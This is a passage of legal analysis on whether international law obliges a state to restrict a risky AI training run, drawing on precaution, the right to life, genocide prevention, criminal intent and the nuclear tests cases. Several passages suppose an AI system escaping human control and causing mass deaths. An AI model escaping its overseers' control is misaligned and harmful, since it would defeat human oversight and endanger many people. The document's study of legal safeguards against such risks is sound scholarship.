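The declaration is not binding. The leading judicial text on its legal effect is *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. It concerns states that sponsor companies to explore and mine the deep seabed. Mining regulations had already made Principle 15 binding on those states. The Chamber added that precaution is part of their general duty of due diligence even where the regulations do not apply. Where the scientific evidence is insufficient, a state that disregards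 "plausible indications of potential risks" breaches that duty.

State A is in a similar position to a sponsoring state, because in both cases a private company wants to carry out a risky activity that the state can control. But a sponsoring state has accepted a treaty on the seabed and agreed to answer for its contractor's compliance, while State A has accepted nothing comparable for AI.

The Chamber also observed that many treaties had repeated the Rio wording and that this had "initiated a trend" towards making precaution customary law. A commentary from the American Society of International Law (ASIL) treats the opinion as further support for that trend. But a trend implies that precaution was not yet fully customary law in 2011.

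### Is precaution a general principle of law?

Druzin and colleagues list treaties that apply precaution to the climate, the ozone layer, the sea, biodiversity, chemicals and genetically modified organisms. They also cite a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement that allows provisional food safety measures when the evidence is insufficient. They argue that precaution was always meant to protect people, since the Rio Declaration places human beings at the centre of its concerns. The earlier Stockholm Declaration of 1972 described both the natural and the man-made environment as essential to the right to life.

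Several authorities are more doubtful, and the professors acknowledge them mostly in footnotes. In 1998, in a dispute over Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef, the WTO's Appellate Body found that the precautionary principle still awaited authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. In 2006, a WTO panel on genetically modified crops noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst believes that states must take precautions against serious environmental harm, but wrote in 2007 that the principle applied only to the environment in general international law.

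Philippe Sands and his co-authors write in their textbook that enough state practice exists to support a strong argument that the precautionary principle is customary law. They also describe a role for the principle outside environmental law, but they concede that states have no uniform understanding of what it means.

The evidence in the article supports a principle of international environmental law much better than one that covers every technology. The article also does little of the usual comparison between legal systems, mentioning American and European law but relying mainly on treaties, European rulings and textbooks. Public health agreements help its case because they show that precaution is not only about nature, but a handful of extensions to food and chemicals does not establish a rule about software.

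State B may not need precaution to be an independent legal principle, because a court can use it to interpret a duty that already binds State A. The Seabed Disputes Chamber did this with due diligence, and the International Court of Justice did it with prevention in its climate opinion. The argument then depends less on the legal status of precaution than on whether the right to life can be interpreted with precaution in mind.

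### Who has to prove what

The most demanding reading of precaution places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) supports this by recommending that activities not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. Judge Weeramantry also defended this reading in a dissent on French nuclear tests, arguing that the party creating a danger usually holds most of the information about it.

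Druzin and colleagues admit that this reading lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in Pulp Mills. They still find it logical to require AI developers to show that they fully understand a product's dangers before marketing it. That requirement would probably keep every advanced model off the market, because developers keep discovering unintended abilities in their models. It would also apply too late for State B, because companies train a model before they market it.

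On a weaker reading, precaution permits a state to act but does not require it to. James Crawford, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, wrote that the principle can justify regulation when there is no clear evidence about a particular risk. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government may base a health measure on a minority scientific opinion if the source is qualified and respected.

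Under these rulings, if State A stopped the run and a trading partner complained, State A would not have to show that most scientists expect a catastrophe. Its measure would still have to satisfy the trade and investment treaties in other respects, for example by not discriminating against foreign companies. Precaution therefore supports State A's right to restrict the run more strongly than its duty to do so.

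### The benefits that caution would cost

A common objection is that caution also harms people. The law professor John McGinnis argues that regulating AI for existential risk would give up substantial and certain benefits to prevent a speculative harm, and that regulators should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, warn that precaution would slow innovation and economic growth.

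In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle can be paralysing, because action and inaction both carry risks and the principle seems to forbid both. State A might lose a cure for a disease if it stops the training run, but it might lose far more if it allows the run to go ahead.

Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration asks for *cost-effective* measures, meaning those that achieve a chosen level of safety at the lowest cost. This differs from a cost-benefit test, which might reject that level of safety because the lost benefits are worth more. They also point out that Sunstein himself made an exception for catastrophes. His "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" supports a large margin of safety against potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate.

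This reply answers those who cite Sunstein against all precautionary regulation of AI, but it does not remove the need to compare losses, because AI can also save lives. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which the professors quote, encourages states to use AI to protect the right to life. A government that blocked a life-saving model without good reason would have to answer for that under the same right.

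The case for a restriction depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose the model would lead to treatments that save a million lives a year, but also carries an expected loss of 8 million lives, which a one-year pause for testing would halve. The pause would prevent an expected 4 million deaths, while a million people would die for lack of the treatments. A permanent ban would prevent all 8 million expected deaths, but after eight years as many people would have died for lack of the treatments. On these assumptions, precaution favours the pause over a permanent ban.

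The case for the pause is stronger because extinction would be irreversible and would also end the model's benefits. If testing shows that the model is safe, the company can go ahead and people receive most of those benefits later. If the tests reveal little, though, each further year of delay becomes harder to defend.

### From a ban on killing to a duty to protect

The main global treaty on the right to life is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), whose Article 6 forbids arbitrary deprivation of life. Druzin and colleagues apply this ban first to AI that governments themselves develop. They argue that no aim could be proportionate to human extinction, however worthwhile the research.

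That argument compares the aim with the worst outcome but leaves out how likely that outcome is. By the same reasoning, a government could never run a laboratory that studies deadly viruses. A proportionality assessment has to include the probability of the harm and the safeguards against it.

The professors accept that human rights treaties, like customary international law, do not directly bind the company in State A. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should avoid harming people's rights, but the principles are not legally binding. State B therefore has to rely on State A's positive duty to protect life.

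The fullest account of that duty is *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018 by the UN Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that monitors compliance with the Covenant. The Committee's general comments do not bind states, but courts and governments treat them as authoritative interpretations.

Under the comment, states must adopt laws or other measures to protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private persons and companies. This is a duty of due diligence, which requires reasonable measures that do not place a disproportionate burden on the state. A state that fails to take such measures may violate the Covenant even if nobody dies.

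The threat does not have to come from a human being. Druzin and colleagues cite the Budayeva case, in which the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for failing to protect a town from mudslides. The Committee lists disease among the threats and expects states to prepare for radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks. Druzin and colleagues infer that the duty would cover an AI system that had escaped human control. It would be odd if a state had to protect people from mudslides but not from a machine built by a company it can regulate.

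### How foreseeable the threat must be

Older European cases set a demanding test. In Osman v. United Kingdom (1998), which concerned police protection for a family, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person. In 1997 the Court rejected a complaint by people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown that its continued operation put them in specific, grave and imminent danger.

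Druzin and colleagues argue that the law has since moved towards precaution. Under the Committee's comment, a threat must be reasonably foreseeable but need not be imminent. In Daniel Billy v. Australia (2022), the Committee considered the danger that rising seas would pose to Torres Strait islanders 10 to 15 years later. However, it found no violation of the right to life, which weakens the case as support for their argument. It upheld the islanders' complaints about their homes and culture instead.

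The professors also rely on European rulings about dangerous activities. Öneryıldız v. Turkey (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people who lived beside it. An expert report had warned the authorities of the danger two years before the explosion. The Court held that Turkey should have acted on the warning. State B could compare the company's estimate to that report.

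But the people had died by the time the Court ruled, and the report had described a well-understood chemical process. The ruling shows that the duty to protect exists before an accident, but not that a court would enforce it when the accident may never happen. The Court came closer to precaution in Tătar v. Romania (2009), which concerned a gold mine that had spilled cyanide. The applicants could not prove that the spill had worsened a young man's asthma, yet the Court found that Romania should have assessed the mine's risks properly and informed the public. It decided that case under the right to respect for private and family life, not the right to life.

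The Committee's comment also says less about precaution than the professors need, because the Committee asks states to "pay due regard to the precautionary approach" only in a paragraph about environmental degradation and climate change. The passage on autonomous weapons is more useful to State B. In the Committee's view, states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation unless they have established that their use conforms with the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on the state developing the weapons. State A can answer that the Committee was discussing machines designed to kill people, but the passage is still a precedent for demanding proof before a technology causes harm.

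In the hypothetical case, a 1% chance that a tenth of humanity will die gives each person about a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, if the risk is evenly spread. That risk is hard to call imminent, but it can be reasonably foreseeable if the assessors' reasoning withstands independent scrutiny, because the comment does not require a threat to be more likely than not.

### KlimaSeniorinnen and the problem of victims

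The European Court of Human Rights addressed a danger to everyone in *Judgment Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). Four older women and an association of older women, Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, complained that the Swiss government was doing too little about global warming. The Court held that a state must effectively protect people from the serious adverse effects of climate change on their lives, health, well-being and quality of life, and found that Switzerland had violated this duty.

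The Court based the duty on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and did not rule separately on the right to life. It did say that a threat to life must be serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, with some closeness in time between the threat and the harm. State A would argue that an event with no precedent is not ascertainable. The Court had the same extensive climate science that later persuaded the International Court of Justice, and found that states knew of the danger and could act.

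The judgment also shows how hard it is for one person to complain about a danger that affects everyone. The Convention does not allow an *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that anyone may bring in the public interest, so an applicant must be a victim. According to a University of Victoria summary (2026), the Court held that individuals in climate cases must face a "high intensity of exposure" to the harm and have a pressing need for individual protection because reasonable measures are absent or inadequate. None of the four women met this test, although heatwaves are especially dangerous to older people.

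The association could bring the case because the Court applied a different test to it. One requirement, quoted in Cornerstone Barristers' *Pioneering Verdict*, is that an association be genuinely qualified to represent people in the country concerned who face specific threats from climate change. *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR’s Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi* (Sefkow-Werner, 2025) contrasts the high threshold for individuals with the mostly formal criteria for associations.

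A resident of State A who challenged the training run would face the same obstacle. A global catastrophe might expose everyone to severe harm, but the resident would find it difficult to show why they needed more protection than others. An association might do better if the Court extended a test it designed for climate change. The Court justified that test partly by the need to share the burden of climate change fairly between generations. That reasoning applies less well to a run that might cause a disaster within a few years.

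### People in other countries

State B's citizens face a further problem, because human rights treaties generally protect people within a state's jurisdiction. Under the Covenant, a state must respect and ensure the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has long read this to mean that a person must meet both conditions. The Human Rights Committee treats them as separate grounds, so the Covenant can protect a person who is outside the state's territory but subject to its jurisdiction.

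For the right to life, the Committee's comment extends jurisdiction to everyone over whose *enjoyment of that right* a state exercises power or effective control. This can include people abroad whose lives the state's activities affect directly and reasonably foreseeably. States must also regulate companies on their territory whose activities have such effects. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) observes that this definition of jurisdiction arguably expands the usual test of whether the state controls the person.

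Druzin and colleagues combine the comment with a 2017 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights on environmental damage. The court accepted that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if it results from activities on their territory. Druzin and colleagues think this principle clearly covers AI development. The word "direct" in the Committee's test makes this less clear. As with "physical consequences" under the no-harm rule, an AI's escape during training might qualify, but later misuse by a terrorist probably would not.

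The European Court of Human Rights takes a narrower view. In its Grand Chamber decision *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), issued on the same day as the Swiss judgment, it rejected a complaint by young people in Portugal against all 33 countries. It accepted jurisdiction only for Portugal, where the applicants lived, although they had argued that climate change called for an exception. The complaint against Portugal failed too, because the applicants had not first used the Portuguese courts.

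Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* notes that the ruling is consistent with earlier cases and that a different result could have brought climate complaints from all over the world to the Court. Verfassungsblog's *States’ Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024) argues that the ruling leaves a gap in protection and differs from the approach of the Inter-American Court and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. An AI case would involve fewer host states than a climate case, but a single training run could still produce billions of foreign applicants. If State A belonged only to the European system, a complaint by State B's citizens would almost certainly fail.

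State B can avoid this problem by relying on the duty that State A undoubtedly owes to people in State A, whom a global catastrophe would also kill. If that duty requires State A to restrict the run, people abroad benefit as well. The European Convention allows a member state to complain about how another treats its own population, so State B could bring this case if both were members.

Most such complaints cannot be brought against the United States or China, the two countries with the largest AI industries. The United States has ratified the Covenant but does not allow individuals to complain to the Committee, while China has signed the Covenant without ratifying it. Neither is a party to the European Convention. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is also customary law and therefore binds every state, but customary status does not give any court jurisdiction to hear a complaint.

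### An assessment, a licence or a ban

Druzin and colleagues quote the European Court's standard for dangerous activities, under which a state must regulate their "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision", but they do not choose a form of regulation. They also stress that states must keep assessing the risks, investigate deaths and prosecute those at fault. In their view, a developer who goes ahead despite a grave and unpredictable risk should bear heavier responsibility. Prosecution might deter recklessness, but it would be useless after an extinction.

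A risk assessment is the easiest demand to justify, as it was under the no-harm rule. The Seabed Disputes Chamber's reasoning supports this demand, because a state that fails to examine plausible indications of a risk has disregarded them.

A licensing requirement also has good support. The Committee requires a legal framework to protect against foreseeable threats, and no law of State A covers the training run. This gap is State A's clearest failing under the right to life, and State B can rely on it without proving that the run should never happen. A licensing law could impose testing and pauses modelled on the Trail Smelter regime, but unlike the professors' proposal on market access, it would have to apply before training begins.

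A ban is much harder to derive. Courts leave states considerable freedom to choose how to protect life, and the European Court did not prescribe particular measures even after finding a violation in the Swiss case. The Committee's reference to disproportionate burdens would also count against a ban if State A could reduce the risk sufficiently by other means.

Refusal would become more plausible if an authority tested every available safeguard and the estimate stayed at 1%. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a one-in-10,000 annual chance of death as the highest risk an industry should impose on a member of the public. The run would impose about ten times that risk on every resident of State A, and State A would have to explain why an AI company should be allowed a higher limit than a chemical plant.

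## Genocide prevention and the claimed ban on endangering humanity

The right to life belongs to individual people, and courts struggle to identify a victim when everyone is in equal danger. A rule protecting humanity as a whole would avoid that problem, but no treaty contains one. The nearest established rule is the duty to prevent genocide, which binds states even when someone else would carry out the killing. In 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further and declared a peremptory ban on irreversible damage to the ecosystem that supports life.

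### Serbia's failure at Srebrenica

The Genocide Convention of 1948 defines genocide as killing, or certain other acts, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. In Article 1, the parties promise to prevent the crime as well as punish it. The convention does not explain what prevention requires.

The International Court of Justice gave its main ruling on the duty to prevent genocide in 2007, in a case that Bosnia brought against Serbia. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces had captured the town of Srebrenica and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. The Court did not find that Serbia had committed this genocide or been complicit in it, but it held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent it. Serbia had influence over the killers because it had financed and supplied the Bosnian Serb army. Its leaders could hardly have been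 unaware of the danger, yet they made no attempt to stop the massacre.

Under the 2007 judgment, once a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a "serious risk" of genocide, it must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent the genocide. The standard is due diligence, but a state that makes no effort cannot excuse itself by proving that it would have failed anyway, because several states acting together might have succeeded.

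The duty also applies beyond a state's borders, as it did for Serbia. How much a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide, which varies with its distance from the events, its political and other links to those people, and its legal powers. By this measure, State A would have to do a great deal, because it can inspect or halt a computation in its own data centres. A country that sold the company its chips would have less influence, and State B could do little more than protest.

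Two other parts of the judgment give less support to a general duty to prevent catastrophes. The Court warned that it was not setting out rules for every treaty that contains a duty of prevention. It also held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if someone commits genocide. The obligation to act begins earlier, and the Court thought any other view "would be absurd". But a government that ignores a serious risk has not broken the convention if no genocide follows.

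The Court took that condition from the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, under which a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. State A could therefore have used the 2007 judgment against every preventive duty in State B's case, including the no-harm rule, by arguing that nothing unlawful happens until the catastrophe, even if the catastrophe were human extinction and left no state to bring a claim.

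### The Myanmar judgment of 2026

On 19 November 2026 the Court abandoned the condition. The Gambia had sued Myanmar over its 2017 military operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the Court considered that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The judges held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) notes that the Court had never before held a state responsible for committing genocide.

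The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) deals with prevention separately, in paragraphs 471 to 488. The majority knowingly departed from earlier case law and held that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent genocide without a finding that genocide took place, as N1's *Presuda ICY-a o obvezi sprječavanja genocida drastično mijenja međunarodno pravo*, a Croatian account of a Guardian report, explains. A state can now breach the duty when there is only a serious risk of genocide. Pavlopoulos (2026) discussed the ruling in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide* on Just Security on 3 December.

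Tom Dannenbaum, a law professor at Stanford, told the Guardian that the Court had closed an illogical gap between the duty and the conditions for breaching it. As a result, he said, a state could be responsible for ignoring a serious risk even if no genocide followed, and a court could rule on the failure to prevent without deciding whether genocide had occurred. Eirik Bjorge of the University of Bristol said that lawyers had heavily criticised the previous position.

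Judge Peter Tomka of Slovakia called the new reading confusing and close to bizarre. He warned that it could politicise the Court by encouraging states to file cases to obtain its orders. He also thought it might give powerful states more responsibility to intervene, because they have more influence over those who might commit genocide. Tomka's concern about a flood of cases is reasonable, but requiring a serious risk would exclude many of them. It also seems right that a duty based on influence should be greater for states with more influence.

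State A could try to limit the ruling by arguing that the judges did not need to decide whether a state can breach the duty to prevent genocide when none occurs, because they found that Myanmar's own forces had committed it. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) lists Myanmar's breach of that duty as a failure to prevent genocide by non-Rohingya civilians acting alongside the security forces. The bench was also unusually divided. EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) counts eleven separate opinions and observes that the Court's membership is changing, although it discusses both points in connection with the finding of genocide and the evidence for it.

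The ruling on prevention is still likely to last, because it makes the duty to prevent genocide consistent with the Court's decisions on the Costa Rica road and the climate, neither of which required harm for a breach. The Myanmar judgment helps State B mainly by removing the most awkward precedent on timing.

State B would still need strong evidence. Aceris Law reports that proving a state failed to prevent genocide requires a high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. Because the duty concerns a risk, State B would have to prove convincingly that the risk was serious and that State A knew or should have known of it, but not that the feared event was highly certain to happen. The company's estimate would be better proof that State A knew of the risk than that the risk was serious.

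### Whether a training run can create a risk of genocide

The duty covers only genocide, so someone must be likely to act with intent to destroy a protected group. State A need not share that intent, as Serbia's responsibility shows. Suppose an extremist movement is trying to obtain the finished model to design a pathogen and release it among an ethnic minority. If State A learns of this and lets the training run proceed without securing the model against theft, it may breach the duty even if the movement never succeeds.

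Without an identified group of likely perpetrators, the argument is much weaker. Almost any powerful technology could one day help someone commit genocide, but that general possibility is hard to describe as a serious risk that someone will. A useful comparison is Nicaragua's case against Germany at the International Court of Justice over German arms exports to Israel, in which Germany denies that the Court has jurisdiction. N1 quotes the political scientist Daniela Huber, who thinks Germany's responsibility no longer necessarily depends on whether Israel's conduct in Gaza is genocide. But those exports have a known recipient that is using force against a known population, whereas a model in training has no users yet.

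The Genocide Convention is least likely to cover the most feared accident, in which an AI system escapes human control. Article 4 provides for punishing "persons", meaning rulers, officials and private individuals. A computer system is none of these, so deaths it caused on its own would probably not be genocide. The definition also requires intent to destroy a group "as such". A disaster that killed people regardless of nationality or religion would not qualify unless somebody had intended to destroy particular groups. Even a person who tried to kill everyone might fall outside the definition, because he would not have chosen his victims for belonging to a group.

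In most versions of the invented case, the duty to prevent genocide is therefore only an analogy. States accepted that duty in a treaty that defines the crime, and the Court said in 2007 that its reasoning might not carry over to other duties of prevention. Still, it seems perverse that a state must act on a serious risk that one people will be destroyed but may ignore an equally serious risk to all peoples. The analogy can help to interpret the no-harm rule, which does not require intent, but it cannot replace that rule.

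### The Inter-American Court's peremptory norm

The Inter-American Court's Advisory Opinion OC-32/25 comes closer to a ban on endangering humanity as such. Chile and Colombia asked the court in January 2023 what human rights law requires of states in the climate emergency. In its answer, published in July 2025, the court declared a *jus cogens* norm prohibiting human conduct capable of irreversibly affecting the interdependence and vital balance of the common ecosystem that makes the life of species possible.

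The majority relied on the principle of effectiveness, which holds that courts should interpret legal protections so that they work in practice. States already recognise some rules protecting human beings as peremptory. The majority reasoned that those rules would mean little if states remained free to destroy the natural conditions on which every human life depends, and that the ban on destroying those conditions must therefore be peremptory too.

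This part of the opinion passed by four votes to three. The court's president, Nancy Hernández López of Costa Rica, voted against it, as did Humberto Sierra Porto of Colombia and Patricia Pérez Goldberg of Chile. They did not think the majority had shown that the international community accepts such a norm.

That objection follows from the usual test for identifying a peremptory norm, which the International Law Commission set out in its 2022 conclusions. An advocate must prove two things:

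- the norm belongs to general international law, usually because it is already custom;
- the international community of states as a whole accepts that no state may depart from the norm, and that only a later norm of the same rank can change it.

The Commission requires acceptance by "a very large and representative majority" of states, so a few objectors cannot block a norm. Evidence of acceptance may come from public statements, diplomatic correspondence, legislation, national court decisions, treaties and resolutions. International judgments can help identify a norm, but they do not replace acceptance by states.

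The majority's reasoning shows why a ban on destroying the conditions for life *ought* to be peremptory, but it does much less to show that states already treat it as peremptory. The clearest evidence that they do not is their position on nuclear weapons. A large nuclear war could irreversibly damage the ecosystem, yet the nuclear powers and many of their allies maintain that no general rule forbids using these weapons. Judge Shahabuddeen's argument about the limits of sovereignty does not prove that states accept a peremptory norm either.

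The International Court of Justice did not follow the Inter-American majority. Its climate opinion, delivered about three weeks later, described the duty to protect the climate system as owed to all states but did not call it peremptory. The Court did not reject the idea, and it had not been asked to list peremptory norms. But without its support, the claim rests on the votes of four judges in a regional court.

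Their opinion could matter more if State A were a Latin American party to the American Convention on Human Rights, because the Inter-American Court expects national judges in those states to check domestic law against its interpretations. An association challenging the training run in State A's courts could then ask them to apply the norm. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it, so American courts have no such duty.

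Even a judge who accepts the norm would face a further problem, because its wording protects an ecosystem. An engineered disease could kill 800 million people and leave nearly every other species unharmed. Humans are arguably among the species whose life the norm protects, but the norm refers to the balance that makes life possible, and that balance might survive the disease. The norm would apply more naturally if the assessors feared that an uncontrolled system would start a nuclear war or consume natural resources on a huge scale. As with Shahabuddeen's argument, only some of the outcomes behind the 1% estimate would count.

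### The developer who knows but does not want the harm

International criminal law applies to individuals, so it might offer a way around State A's inaction. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try people, but not companies, for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Suppose that the company's chief executive reads the 1% estimate, sincerely hopes that nothing will go wrong, and starts the run.

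The executive in the invented case has no genocidal intent, because she is aware of a danger but does not want to destroy anyone. The Myanmar judgment does not change this, although it made such intent easier to find in some respects. Deen-Racsmány (2026), in *The Gambia versus Myanmar and the nature of genocidal “Intent to Destroy”*, explained that earlier decisions required an intent to destroy a group physically or biologically, and urged the Court to reconsider. The Court then held that destruction is not confined to the death or biological destruction of a group's members. It also confirmed that genocidal intent can exist alongside other motives, a point that Justice in Conflict's *What the ICJ’s ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (2026) illustrates with counter-terrorism. An executive who wanted to destroy a people therefore could not defend herself by pointing to her commercial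 aims.

Crimes against humanity require a widespread or systematic attack directed against civilians. The accused must know of the attack but need not intend to destroy a group. The attack need not be military, but under the Rome Statute of 1998, the ICC's founding treaty, it must further the policy of a state or organisation. The executive's project endangers civilians as a side effect, as a badly run chemical plant does, rather than targeting them. War crimes require an armed conflict, and aggression requires the use of armed force by a state.

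Her state of mind would be a problem even if a prosecutor overcame these obstacles. Unless another provision sets a different standard, Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2009, ICC judges reviewing the charges against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, held that accepting a risk does not meet this standard. In the case of Thomas Lubanga, another Congolese militia leader, the ICC's appeals judges described the standard in 2014 as "virtual certainty".

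A 1% chance is far below virtual certainty, and on this reading even a 60% chance would probably fall short. National criminal law is often stricter, since many countries punish a person who knowingly takes an unjustified risk with other people's lives. The International Court of Justice also used a somewhat lower standard for the act of killing in the Myanmar case. According to Aceris Law, intentional killing there included conduct by someone who knew that death was a likely consequence. A 1% chance would not meet that standard either, and genocide would still require the further intent to destroy a group.

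The Rome Statute makes a military commander responsible for his troops' crimes if he should have known of them and failed to prevent them. But a subordinate must have committed a crime with the necessary intent, and none of the company's engineers has done so. Judges may not extend the existing crimes by analogy to cover the executive, because Article 22 requires them to interpret definitions strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

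A rule for states can reasonably be broader than a rule of criminal law. Criminal defendants may go to prison, so it is fair to require proof of a guilty mind and clear notice of the crime. State B is asking State A to inspect or suspend a project, which punishes nobody. The executive's lack of criminal intent therefore does not defeat a claim that State A has failed to exercise due diligence.

### New crimes and a moratorium

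Several proposals would criminalise recklessness on a global scale. *Endangering Humanity*, a 2017 article by the political theorist Catriona McKinnon, argues for a new international crime of "postericide", defined as intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the extinction or near extinction of humanity. The extinction would not have to occur. This crime fits the executive better than any existing offence, if part of the 1% risk is a risk of extinction and taking that risk is reckless. But no treaty contains it, and a proposal for a new crime suggests that present law does not cover the conduct.

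A proposed crime of ecocide has more political support. In 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa asked the ICC's members to add it to the Rome Statute. An expert panel's 2021 definition covers unlawful or wanton acts committed with knowledge of a "substantial likelihood" of severe and either widespread or long-term environmental damage. This would lower the mental standard well below virtual certainty, but a 1% chance might not count as a substantial likelihood. The definition also protects the environment, so it raises the same difficulty as the Inter-American norm.

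Some supporters of an international moratorium on advanced AI want to use the ICC to enforce it. Current law does not allow this, because breaking a moratorium is not one of the court's four crimes. States would have to create a new offence, such as knowingly training a model above an agreed amount of computing power without permission. A prosecutor would then have to prove only that an executive knew what she was running, not that she wanted or expected a catastrophe, and the court could act before one happened. This solves the problem of intent more neatly than broadening the definition of genocide would.

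Membership would be a difficulty, because the United States and China have not joined the ICC. Even among its members, an amendment that adds a crime does not apply to the nationals or territory of a member that has not accepted it. The court could prosecute an American executive for the new offence if the executive trained a model in the data centres of a state that had accepted the amendment. It could not prosecute a national of State A who trained a model there unless State A accepted the amendment, or the UN Security Council referred the situation to the court and the amendment allowed such referrals.

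## The nuclear test and particle collider cases

State B wants a court to stop the training run before it hurts anyone. Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) for something similar over French nuclear tests in the Pacific, and obtained interim orders in six weeks without proving any damage. Private citizens in several countries sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would destroy the Earth. None of them obtained an order, and most of their suits failed for reasons unrelated to physics.

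### The 1973 order against France

France exploded nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in six of the seven years from 1966 to 1972. Its main site, Mururoa atoll, is about 6,000 kilometres from mainland Australia. Australia said fallout had nevertheless reached its territory, and on 9 May 1973 it asked the ICJ to declare further atmospheric tests unlawful. It also requested provisional measures, which are interim orders that preserve the parties' rights while a case is pending. New Zealand brought its own case the same day.

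France replied by letter that the Court was "manifestly not competent" and stayed away from the hearings. Its 1966 acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction excluded disputes about national defence. Australia relied first on the General Act, a 1928 treaty on settling disputes, which France considered obsolete. The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973) left this argument for later, because an interim order required only that the provisions Australia cited appear at first sight to offer a basis for jurisdiction.

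Australia's evidence of harm was weak. France pointed to reports by Australia's own radiation advisory committee, which had concluded that the fallout did not endanger the population's health. The Court answered that the scientific information did "not exclude the possibility" that Australia might later prove irreparable damage. It told France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. It did not extend the order to Australia's other claims, which included a right to be free from atmospheric tests by any country.

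That standard would favor State B, since nobody can exclude the possibility of harm from the run. But Australia's complaint concerned fallout that had already landed on its soil, and it argued that the fallout's arrival without its consent violated its sovereignty whether or not anyone fell ill. A training run sends nothing into State B unless something goes wrong. The Court has also become stricter since 1973.

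France continued testing in the summers of 1973 and 1974, which Australia called a deliberate breach of the order. Lawyers disagreed at the time about whether provisional measures were binding. The Court settled the question only in 2001, when it held in LaGrand (Germany v. United States) that they are binding.

### The promises that ended the case

In June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would soon move its nuclear tests underground. In July President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference that the current round of atmospheric tests would be the last, and in October the defence minister said that there would be none in 1975.

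Australia's attorney-general told the Australian Senate that France had given the country no legal protection against further tests. But the International Court of Justice (1974) held, by nine votes to six, that the French statements, taken together, were a binding undertaking. Because Australia's real aim was to end the tests, the court found that there was no longer a dispute to decide.

The Court therefore never ruled on whether the tests were lawful. The article *Word Made Law* describes this as a choice not to confront the issue, and suggests that the majority might in any case have found too little evidence of an injury caused by France alone. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Court*, Surabhi Ranganathan, an international lawyer at Cambridge, connects the 1974 judgment with the later dismissal of the Marshall Islands cases and argues that the Court has often used formalistic reasoning to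 decline nuclear weapons cases. State B should expect the Court to be similarly reluctant to decide a case about AI.

It is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed to France's decision. Ranganathan quotes a delegate from Vanuatu who said progress towards ending atmospheric tests in the Pacific came only after Australia and New Zealand went to court. Judge Isaac Forster of Senegal, who voted with the majority, thought the move underground was a technical step that was due anyway.

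Judge André Gros of France also argued that there had never been a legal dispute, because for ten years Australia had expressed only regret and concern in its diplomatic notes. Australia first called the tests unlawful in January 1973, after a change of government. His argument is another reason for State B to allege a breach in its first note.

### When a promise binds a state

Under the 1974 judgment, a state's public statement about its future conduct creates a legal obligation if the state intends to be bound. The promise can be spoken or written, and no other state has to accept it or give anything in return. The Court based this rule on good faith, because other governments may rely on a state's public promises. It held that France's statements could not be read as reserving "an arbitrary power of reconsideration".

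The judges looked for the intention in the words and the circumstances. They gave most weight to the president's statements because a head of state speaks for the state in international relations. They also said that a judge should interpret a statement narrowly when it limits a state's freedom. Under the International Law Commission's 2006 guiding principles, foreign ministers and heads of government can make such promises too, and only clear and specific terms create an obligation.

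Later judges have been more cautious about treating public statements as binding. In 1975 the president of Mali told a news agency that his country would accept a mediation commission's decision on its border with what is now Burkina Faso. In 1986 a chamber of the ICJ held that his statement did not bind Mali, because the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement. France in 1974 had been addressing the whole world and could not easily have bound itself in any other way.

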